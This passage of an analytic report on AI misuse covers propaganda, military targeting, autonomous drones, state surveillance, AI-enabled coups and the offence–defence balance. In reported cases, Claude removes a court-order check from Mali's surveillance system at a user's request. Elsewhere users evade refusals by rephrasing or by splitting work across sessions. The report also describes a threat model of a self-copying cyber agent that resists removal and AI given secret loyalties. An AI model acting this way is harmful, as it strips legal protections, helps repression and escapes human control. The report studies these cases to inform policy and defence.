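The Malaysian platform managed about 1,000 accounts, each of which behaved normally for a while before joining a campaign. Its operators, whom Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, had loaded it with census data and millions of voter records so that it could exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. But the accounts mainly inflated numbers of views and likes, and Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign spread to real communities. In Kenya, an operator had Claude write batches of 50 posts that were meant to look spontaneous, but they reached no real people.

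A swarm would have to carry on thousands of conversations, and the persuasion experiments suggest that current models could do so. Those experiments don't show whether platforms would notice the accounts, or whether a false consensus moves people as much as a good argument does. People have built large networks of personas, but no published case shows one fooling a large community.

### General distrust

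Propaganda might do more damage by making people doubt true information than by making them believe false information. Once everyone knows that AI can fake a video, a politician caught on a real one can call it a fake. Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University, who has studied deepfakes in several countries, considers the slow loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes, and points out that election results can't show this loss. If he is right, even a clumsy fake does harm, because viewers who spot it learn to distrust what they see.

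Checking whether media is AI-generated is also difficult. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most of them could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

The evidence that AI has already reduced trust is much weaker. KPBS cites a survey in which 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 58 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans. The survey measures worry about other people's beliefs, which months of warnings about deepfakes could have caused on their own. To show that AI lowered trust, researchers would have to separate its effect from other causes of distrust in politicians and the press.

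General distrust also fits the definition of misuse poorly. An operator who spreads fakes to make people doubt everything is misusing AI. But the public could also gradually stop believing videos because thousands of campaigns and advertisers each use AI for their own purposes. That would be structural harm, because nobody wanted it, even if some of those users were also misusing AI.

### Whether political harm can meet the threshold

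The threshold for serious harm is based only on casualties and damage, so even an influence operation that swung a national election might not meet it. None of the operations described here has been shown to have met it, and most were unlikely to, however well they worked.

Propaganda can cause serious harm by provoking violence. A Russian operative in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he turned to claims from anonymous sources instead. If a broadcast of such claims led soldiers to massacre a village, the deaths would count as serious harm. But the soldiers would also have chosen to shoot, and investigators would have to work out whether the soldiers would have done so without the broadcast and whether the operative could have written it without AI.

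A separate threshold for political harm could count any operation that changes who governs a country. Researchers could test this in principle by comparing the number of votes the operation changed with the margin of victory, but they would need to know who saw the material and how those people would otherwise have voted. Social media companies hold much of the data on who saw what, and Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University calls researchers' dependence on them "problematic". No such comparison is possible for distrust, because nobody can say how much is too much, and some distrust of what appears online is sensible.

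## War, surveillance and the seizure of power

Governments can do far more harm with AI than propagandists can. That harm counts as misuse in this report because the definition depends on intention rather than legality, though the word is an awkward fit. An army that chooses bombing targets with AI may be obeying its country's laws, and the software's maker may have sold it for that purpose.

The claim must therefore count everyone whom soldiers, police or spies deliberately hurt with the help of AI, lawfully or not, and everyone hurt when somebody uses AI to seize power. Few people want to prevent all of these harms. When a Ukrainian drone crew kills invading Russian soldiers, the deaths count as harm from misuse, but hardly anyone who worries about AI would put effort into stopping the crew. So a high death toll in war is better evidence for the harm claim than for the effort claim.

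Errors are harder to classify. Suppose a program mistakes a baker for a militant and a pilot bombs the baker's house. If everyone involved had good reason to think the program was reliable, this is an autonomous failure. If the commander knew that one in ten of the people the program identified as militants were not, and ordered the strikes anyway, it is misuse, because he accepted such deaths in advance.

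### Choosing targets

For +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that rated how likely Gaza's residents were to be militants. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. Humans still approved each strike, but one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers said they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli army disputed this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined every target independently.

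If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not strike everyone on the list. The officers also said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a senior commander. A single strike that killed 100 people would pass the threshold for serious harm. But army commanders set those limits, and they could have set them without AI. The officers said AI's contribution was to supply enough targets to keep the bombers busy.

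The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* (2025) reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources told the newspaper that officers had used the recordings to help identify bombing targets. Microsoft cut the unit off from some services the month after the article appeared.

If human misuse of AI has already caused serious harm, it has most likely done so in war. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war there. If AI were responsible for even 1 per cent of them, it would have caused more than 700 deaths, while the published cases of AI-assisted hacking and biology include no confirmed deaths. There is no good basis for choosing 1 per cent rather than zero or 20, because nobody knows whom the Israeli army would have bombed without the software.

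American forces have used AI in at least two recent operations. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support its operations in the Iran war. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Al Jazeera reported that Anthropic's Claude was also used in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Neither account describes the work, which could have been anything from summarising documents to ranking targets, so neither shows that the models contributed to any particular strike or death.

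### Weapons that choose targets themselves

With many of Ukraine's AI-guided drones, a human operator picks the target on a video screen and software flies the drone the last part of the way, so jamming the radio link no longer stops it. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the software raises the rate at which drones hit the chosen target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This is unusually direct evidence of uplift because it compares attacks with and without the software, but it does not measure how often operators chose the wrong target.

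Anthropic found that a small group of Russian freelancers had used Claude since May 2026 to write software for a swarm of explosive drones meant to work without a human operator. A small language model on board could select targets, including people, and order the detonation on its own. The group trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage to sort images into "enemy" and "friendly", so a civilian would be labelled as one or the other. They repeatedly used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the demonstration target.

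The freelancers tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that a swarm ever flew or killed anyone. The group claimed funding from Russian state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, which Anthropic could not verify. If the claim is false, the case is more worrying in one respect, because a few freelancers got this far without state support.

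### Planning and command

Commanders also use AI to plan. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the work Claude supported for the American military, and holds that operational decisions belong to the military alone. Those decisions can still depend heavily on software, because an officer who chooses among three plans drafted by a model may never consider others.

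Anthropic banned a user who had Claude help build about 16 software modules for planning how to defeat an opponent's air defences. The company linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The modules ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, worked out which to suppress first, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over a campaign of several days. Partway through the work, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. The software ran simulations, and Anthropic reports no use in combat.

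The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks automating command could reduce the risk of catastrophe in some scenarios by making decisions more precise and considered. It could also speed up escalation or give an enemy a system to hack. These are general arguments, and which effect is larger probably depends on whether commanders use the time AI saves to think longer or to strike sooner.

### Escalation between states

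Faster attacks can make a crisis more dangerous even if nobody wants a war. Suppose two rivals each take an hour to check whether a warning of attack is real. If one of them automates its forces so that it can destroy the other's missiles in ten minutes, the other could lose its missiles before it finishes checking. It may automate too, or decide to launch on a warning it hasn't checked.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Nothing was at stake in the games, and the 95 per cent figure would be more informative alongside results from human leaders playing them. The result is a reason not to let a model decide whether to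 use nuclear weapons, but a weaker reason to expect war when a model only advises someone who can ignore it.

Nuclear-armed states seem to agree on keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) cites public statements in which they express this preference. Those statements don't cover the sensors, analysts and conventional forces that shape what a leader believes when making that decision.

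Much of this danger is structural rather than misuse. If two governments automate because each fears the other, they could end up in a war by accident. Soldiers would still fire every missile on purpose, but AI would have contributed by shortening the time to think, which neither government wanted. Counting all the deaths as misuse would ignore why the missiles were launched.

### Military cyber agents

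Dubber and Lazar worry most about an AI agent that would plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state, unsupervised. They think people have worried too much about killer robots and too little about software, which can keep going without the fuel and ammunition that robots need. In their worst case, such an agent spreads across the internet, attacks power, water and fuel systems, and survives every attempt to remove it.

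Dubber and Lazar first go through a cyberattack stage by stage. They find that AI tools could already do every stage independently or nearly independently except the last, in which the attacker decides what damage to do and when. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed an agent that could carry out a whole attack. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has completed AISI's simulated 32-step intrusion, and Anthropic has seen groups of agents attack several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. This evidence supports their findings on the early stages, but it is still doubtful that AI can handle the last one. People still chose the victims in Anthropic's cases, and when Claude tried to reach the control systems of Monterrey's water utility, none of the passwords it tried worked.

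The next part of the argument is why states would want to use AI agents as weapons. States already threaten each other's infrastructure because the prospect of blackouts and civilian deaths is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. A small state that can't afford nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push states into fielding these agents before testing them properly. It is easy to believe that states would want such agents, but less certain that they would rush to field them. An agent that ignores its orders might black out an ally or start a war, and armed forces usually dislike weapons they can't call off.

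The worst case also requires the agent to be almost impossible to remove. It would copy itself to many networks and split its model into pieces that run on different machines, so that the surviving parts could rebuild whatever defenders deleted. Dubber and Lazar concede that slow and unreliable connections would make such a model run badly, but they think well-funded states could solve this engineering problem within a few years. They also argue that defenders could miss the movement of such large files, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without prompt detection.

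The reply is only partly convincing. A thief has to move the data once, whereas an agent would have to keep running on expensive chips that belong to someone else, who presumably wants to use them. An agent could run on neglected computers and stay idle most of the time, but that would also make it slower to adapt when defenders respond.

A cyber agent could do serious harm even if it could be removed. Dubber and Lazar note that NotPetya and WannaCry, another 2017 worm, together caused more than $14 billion in damage, although neither could adapt to what it found. That makes a billion-dollar attack by an AI agent more believable. But not all the damage from such an agent would be misuse. If it escaped from a laboratory and shut down power stations that nobody had chosen as targets, that would be an autonomous failure, and Dubber and Lazar describe their own scenario as a loss of control.

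### Weapons and surveillance on a small budget

AI may matter more to groups that could not hire engineers than to large states, which always could. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several such groups. One, a cell in northern Yemen, used Claude Code in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The members divided the work among several copies of Claude, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code.

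The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, since members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. The company's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the members hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built simulation tools that did not need Claude. The cell already had the hardware and some expertise, so Claude's contribution was software, and a failed launch is weak evidence that this was enough to produce a working weapon.

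An Iran-linked user who was trying to find targets had Claude help compile handbooks on American naval forces in the region. The handbooks drew on ships' and aircraft's public transponder codes, commercial satellite images and websites that showed ships' movements. They also listed known flaws in shipboard equipment and American personnel named in the captions of military photographs. All of this information was public, but AI made it easier to collect and organize, which is useful to a navy with few analysts. Anthropic describes no attack that used the handbooks.

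In Syria, a user who worked in Chinese and spoke no Arabic tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. The user extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels with software other than Claude. Claude then picked out people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The user noted which of them had relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, because China's police could pressure those relatives.

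Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and played the role of an Arabic-speaking expert checking whether the deception was believable. It refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. The company does not report whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

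The Malian case affected far more people. A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build most of Lakana 360, a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. An officer can enter any phone number and get an AI-written dossier.

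Malian law requires a court order before the service can obtain some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the check for this order from the part of the system that writes dossiers. Anthropic banned the account, but Lakana 360 runs on local models in Mali and still works. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opponents and journalists, so the system could easily help them hurt people, though nobody has traced a particular abduction to it.

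Surveillance alone rarely meets the threshold for serious harm, since being watched is not an injury. How much it contributes to serious harm depends on what the police do next and whether they would have found the same people anyway. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, thinks AI is making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Even if he is right about the targets, cheaper surveillance can hurt more people, because a security service that had time to follow only its hundred most prominent critics can now follow the next ten thousand.

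### Replacing the people who might refuse

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check on power by replacing the people who might refuse.

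They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty, which would go unnoticed as other institutions came to rely on it. Or a few people in a government or an AI company could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design while everyone else had weaker ones.

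A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 100 officials, each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does the work of 90 of them and never refuses, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Real officials don't decide independently. When one refuses or obeys, others may do the same, and a ruler can often replace a person who refuses. But when a plot needs fewer people, fewer have a chance to stop it or tell a journalist.

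Amodei similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocrats are limited by what their subordinates are willing to do, and that autocrats with AI would not be. He includes AI companies among the actors who might seize power, though he admits this is awkward for the head of one to say. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a less dramatic example in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He imagines a government ordering a data centre full of AI tax inspectors to go after its political opponents, with none of them leaking, blowing the whistle or resigning.

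Barak thinks the other checks are also weak. Laws that limit government surveillance were written when it took many people, and legislatures and courts have been slower to adopt AI than the executive they are supposed to restrain. AI has already replaced some surveillance staff. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups, which once had many teams of analysts, is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. This is evidence that AI can replace people who write files, but it doesn't show that those analysts would ever have refused to do the work.

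One objection is that present AI can't seize a country without soldiers to occupy buildings and arrest people. Armed drones could do some of this, but people still have to fuel, arm and repair them, and those people can refuse, just as soldiers can. AI will therefore probably replace officials well before it replaces troops. The need for troops protects a country better against a sudden coup than against an elected leader who gradually turns the tax office, the police files and the prosecutors against his opponents.

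Another objection is that AI systems might also refuse. Claude declined to name people in the Central African Republic as militants, and it turned down a Chinese user's first request for a report on suppressing unrest. But after the user rephrased the request, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. A government that runs its own models, as Mali's intelligence service does, can also choose one that refuses less often.

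Barak would not rely on refusals even if they worked. A model on a secret network has no access to the news or to people outside, so it may be unable to tell a coup from a legitimate order. He also thinks it undemocratic for a company to build a model that would leak classified information when it disapproved of a policy. He would rather give legislators, courts, journalists and citizens their own strong AI to monitor the government. A government could let an AI inspector read secret files that it would not show a human outsider, because the AI's memory can be erased afterwards. But the government would have to agree to the inspection, and a leader planning to seize power would have good reason to refuse.

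The argument is more persuasive about what AI could make possible than about how likely anyone is to do it. No one has yet taken over a country this way. It might become easier when AI systems reliably do what their users want, which is part of a larger question about how the two risks interact.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who may refuse a government's order reached the American courts. Anthropic had willingly supplied the Pentagon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that Claude was widely deployed there for important work and that his company had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused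 to allow two: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei gave different reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to surveillance. He thought the weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help with research to make them more reliable. He objected to surveillance because AI can combine scattered, harmless facts into a complete picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Better technology would resolve the reliability problem but make the surveillance problem more serious.

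In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

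The Pentagon had argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it cited a case in which Claude would not answer questions from an agency's researchers, and another in which Anthropic objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court's majority found the concern reasonable and held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its model after delivery.

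The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what Anthropic forbids. In November 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as Freedom Bunker reports. That would mean the company is withholding ordinary military software. Anthropic maintains that its only concerns were the two exceptions, which cover the uses that would do most to replace soldiers' judgement or let a government watch everyone.

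The dispute bears on the argument about coups because a company's refusal could substitute for an official's. So far it looks like a weak substitute. The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*, and it can buy from a competitor that sets fewer conditions. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which other developers will notice. But the refusal did bring the disagreement into open court, which would not have happened if an official had quietly carried out the same order.

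In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

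## Whether defences keep up

Premise 4 is that defences lag behind attacks. AI helps both sides, so whether the premise holds depends on the offence-defence balance, which can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model can find 1,000 hidden flaws in a program in a week, and the program's developers can fix 50 a month. Fixing them all will take 20 months. Until then, anyone else with the same model can find the remaining flaws, and an attacker may need only one. After 20 months, the program will be safer than it has ever been. If the developers also use the model to check new code before releasing it, attackers will have little left to find, unless the next model finds another 1,000 flaws that this one missed.

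### Safeguards on the model

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. These measures stop people who give up easily, and they can keep novices from getting advice they couldn't find elsewhere. They are much less effective against hacking, because a security tester and a thief may want the same program, so blocking it also hurts the tester. Anthropic therefore lets security professionals with a legitimate purpose use its models without some of the safeguards.

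Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) acknowledged that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic later found no malicious hacking by users of its most capable models. This is encouraging, but the company may have missed some cases, and it had not released Mythos Preview to the general public.

Developers also monitor accounts and ban those that break the rules. Requests made over several days can reveal a purpose that no single request would. Bans can stop an operation partway through, and the investigations behind them have produced much of the public evidence about misuse. But a ban comes after the work has begun. Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's surveillance system, but the system still works. A banned user can also open another account or go to another developer, as the operator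 of the biology platform did.

### Restricted access

A developer can also keep its strongest model from the public and give it to defenders first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Within a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

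OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Restricted access keeps the strongest tools from ordinary criminals and gives defenders a head start. The head start ends when another developer releases an equally capable model without the same limits, and Anthropic expected many companies to have such models soon. The benefits are also uneven. When a partner fixes software used by a hospital outside the project, the hospital benefits only once it installs the fix. Nobody in the project checks whether the hospital has set up its network safely.

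### How many flaws get fixed

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes modifying what AI systems can do from adapting society to them, and urges more work on adaptation. Patching software is a form of adaptation, and it protects the target whichever AI model the attacker uses, even if he uses none.

AI has made the finding of flaws much faster than the fixing. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

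| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, up from about 6 per cent in May. The true share may be somewhat higher, because 3,225 of the reports were sent without an outside check and some may be false alarms. Fixes protect users only once they are installed, and Anthropic does not claim that they have been.

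In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's figures against its detailed ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger listed only 202 fixes when Anthropic was claiming 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The backlog may therefore be less dangerous than its size suggests.

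Most of the delay comes from needing someone with the right expertise to read each report, reproduce the problem, and write and test a fix. OpenSSL, a project whose encryption software much of the internet uses, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets up to 70. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, only 43 of the roughly 400 reports in the past year led to a published flaw, but the others took about as much work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting reports to its open-source reward programme in October because so many were invalid.

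Companies that repair their own code move faster. Customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes how Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws Mythos had found. It also describes a week in November 2026 when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two American government agencies, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems.

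Attackers seem to be exploiting the delay, but only for a small share of flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports a study by Google's threat researchers, who counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Over the same eight months, the number of flaws published each month doubled, and attackers exploited only about one in 431 of those published in 2026. The researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn newly published flaws into working attacks. An AI agent found one flaw that a group of attackers exploited within four days of its publication.

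Publication used to be less risky because maintainers could agree to keep a flaw secret until a fix was ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now work out an attack from small public clues, so secrecy protects users for less time and maintainers need to release fixes faster. Premise 4 is well supported in the short run for organisations that patch slowly. However, the number of exploited flaws doesn't measure how much damage attackers did, and better detection could explain part of the rise.

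### Defences against biological weapons

In biology, the job that patching does in software is split across several stages. At one of them, companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening can stop someone who has good instructions but no material, whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook. It can't stop an attacker who orders from a company that doesn't screen or who already has the material.

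Vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring limit the damage after a release. They also help against natural epidemics, so the money spent on them isn't wasted if nobody attacks. But each has physical limits. Copying a finished software patch costs almost nothing, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Vaccines are also little use against a chemical weapon.

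### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models weaken every defence that depends on the developer, because the developer can't monitor their use or withdraw them after release. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that now that capable models run on local computers, developers have no prospect of noticing when someone seeks help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Only the defences around the targets remain, so it matters how soon open-weight models match the closed ones that developers restrict.

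Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. One attempt at a simulated attack cost about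 $85 with either version of Opus, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which didn't get as far.

These estimates could be too high or too low. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the gap may be slightly smaller than its results suggest. But *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that were true of Epoch AI's index, the general lag would be nearer eight months than four.

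If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2, and found it still far behind the leading American models on hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

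### How long the targets stand exposed

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters because defenders can use it to prepare. In a hypothetical case, a closed model acquires a dangerous ability and defenders start work that day. Hardening the targets takes 12 months, but an open-weight model matches the ability after 5, which is 7 months before the defences are ready.

exposure = time to harden the targets − lag = 12 − 5 = 7 months

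Delaying the open-weight model by three months would reduce the exposure to four months. Halving the time it takes to harden the targets would instead reduce it to one month. If defenders could do the work in under five months, they would not be exposed to that model.

Some targets will be safe before the 12 months are up. If 1,000 hospitals finish at an even rate over that period, about 583 will still be exposed when the open-weight model arrives, and they will stay exposed for an average of three and a half months. The calculation applies only to attackers who have to wait for the open-weight model. A state that builds or steals a frontier model can start sooner.

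Fixing flaws in some software can take twelve months or more. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes two studies that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat cite. In one, organisations took an average of about 55 days to fix serious flaws in applications. In the other, half of the flaws in components from outside suppliers were still there after 358 days. If organisations fixed the flaws in those components at a steady rate, about three-quarters would remain after five months.

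### Barak and the hospital that cannot patch

Computer scientist Boaz Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. In his Windows on Theory essay, he blames today's insecure software partly on incentives, since companies gain more from adding features than from fixing flaws, and other people often bear the losses from break-ins. If AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between the two. AI could also help with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended. And it could install updates and monitor networks overnight, tedious work that many hospitals and city halls can't afford to hire people to do.

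Barak also argues that if intelligence depends on computing power, and defenders have much more computing power than criminals do, defenders will have the advantage in many contests. He therefore wants to put at least as much effort into getting AI to defenders as into keeping it from attackers.

A hospital is the hardest case for this view. An AI agent can install a patch only if the manufacturer has written one, and hospitals keep expensive equipment for many years. Staff can't restart a patient monitor whenever an update arrives, and a faulty update could do as much harm as an attack. The agent would also need wide access to the hospital's network, which is risky because, as Barak admits, attackers can still trick AI systems. He accepts that attackers may adopt AI before defenders do, and wants companies and governments to give small organisations extra help.

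The evidence from 2026 best supports Barak's argument where a well-funded company owns the code, as at Mozilla. In open-source projects, AI has so far made reports of flaws easier to produce, but it hasn't made it easier to provide the expert attention they need. That may change if AI can check and repair flaws as reliably as it finds them, but a hospital could be attacked before then.

### Toner and the adaptation buffer

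*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding models against theft and building in safeguards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that the danger is real but argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that such restrictions can't work for long. The most capable model at any moment is expensive to build, so governments can keep track of the few companies that build one. But the cost of building a model with a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, falls every year. Something that needed a world-class computing centre can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

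She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with a few enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. She proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could train the operators of power and water systems, build the best models into security software, stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from a large attack. Short delays in releasing open-weight models and better forecasts of dangerous abilities would both lengthen the buffer.

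The buffer may be much too short for the work Toner wants done. Four to seven months is enough to buy masks and warn power companies, but not to develop the universal flu vaccine on her list. Toner concedes that her strategy may not prevent a catastrophe if AI advances very quickly or several new dangers arrive together, but she argues that it is better than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

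Her strategy is stronger if defenders don't have to start over with each new model. A vaccine factory or disease early-warning system that they build for one threat will still be there for the next. But these defences only help if somebody pays for them, and the buffer doesn't help if governments spend it waiting for proof.

### Kapoor and Narayanan and defence at the target

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main defences should lie outside the AI system, where attacks do their damage. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so limiting powerful AI to a few companies would require unprecedented international cooperation. Society would also be relying on a single barrier, and would be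 unprepared if it failed, for instance because somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.

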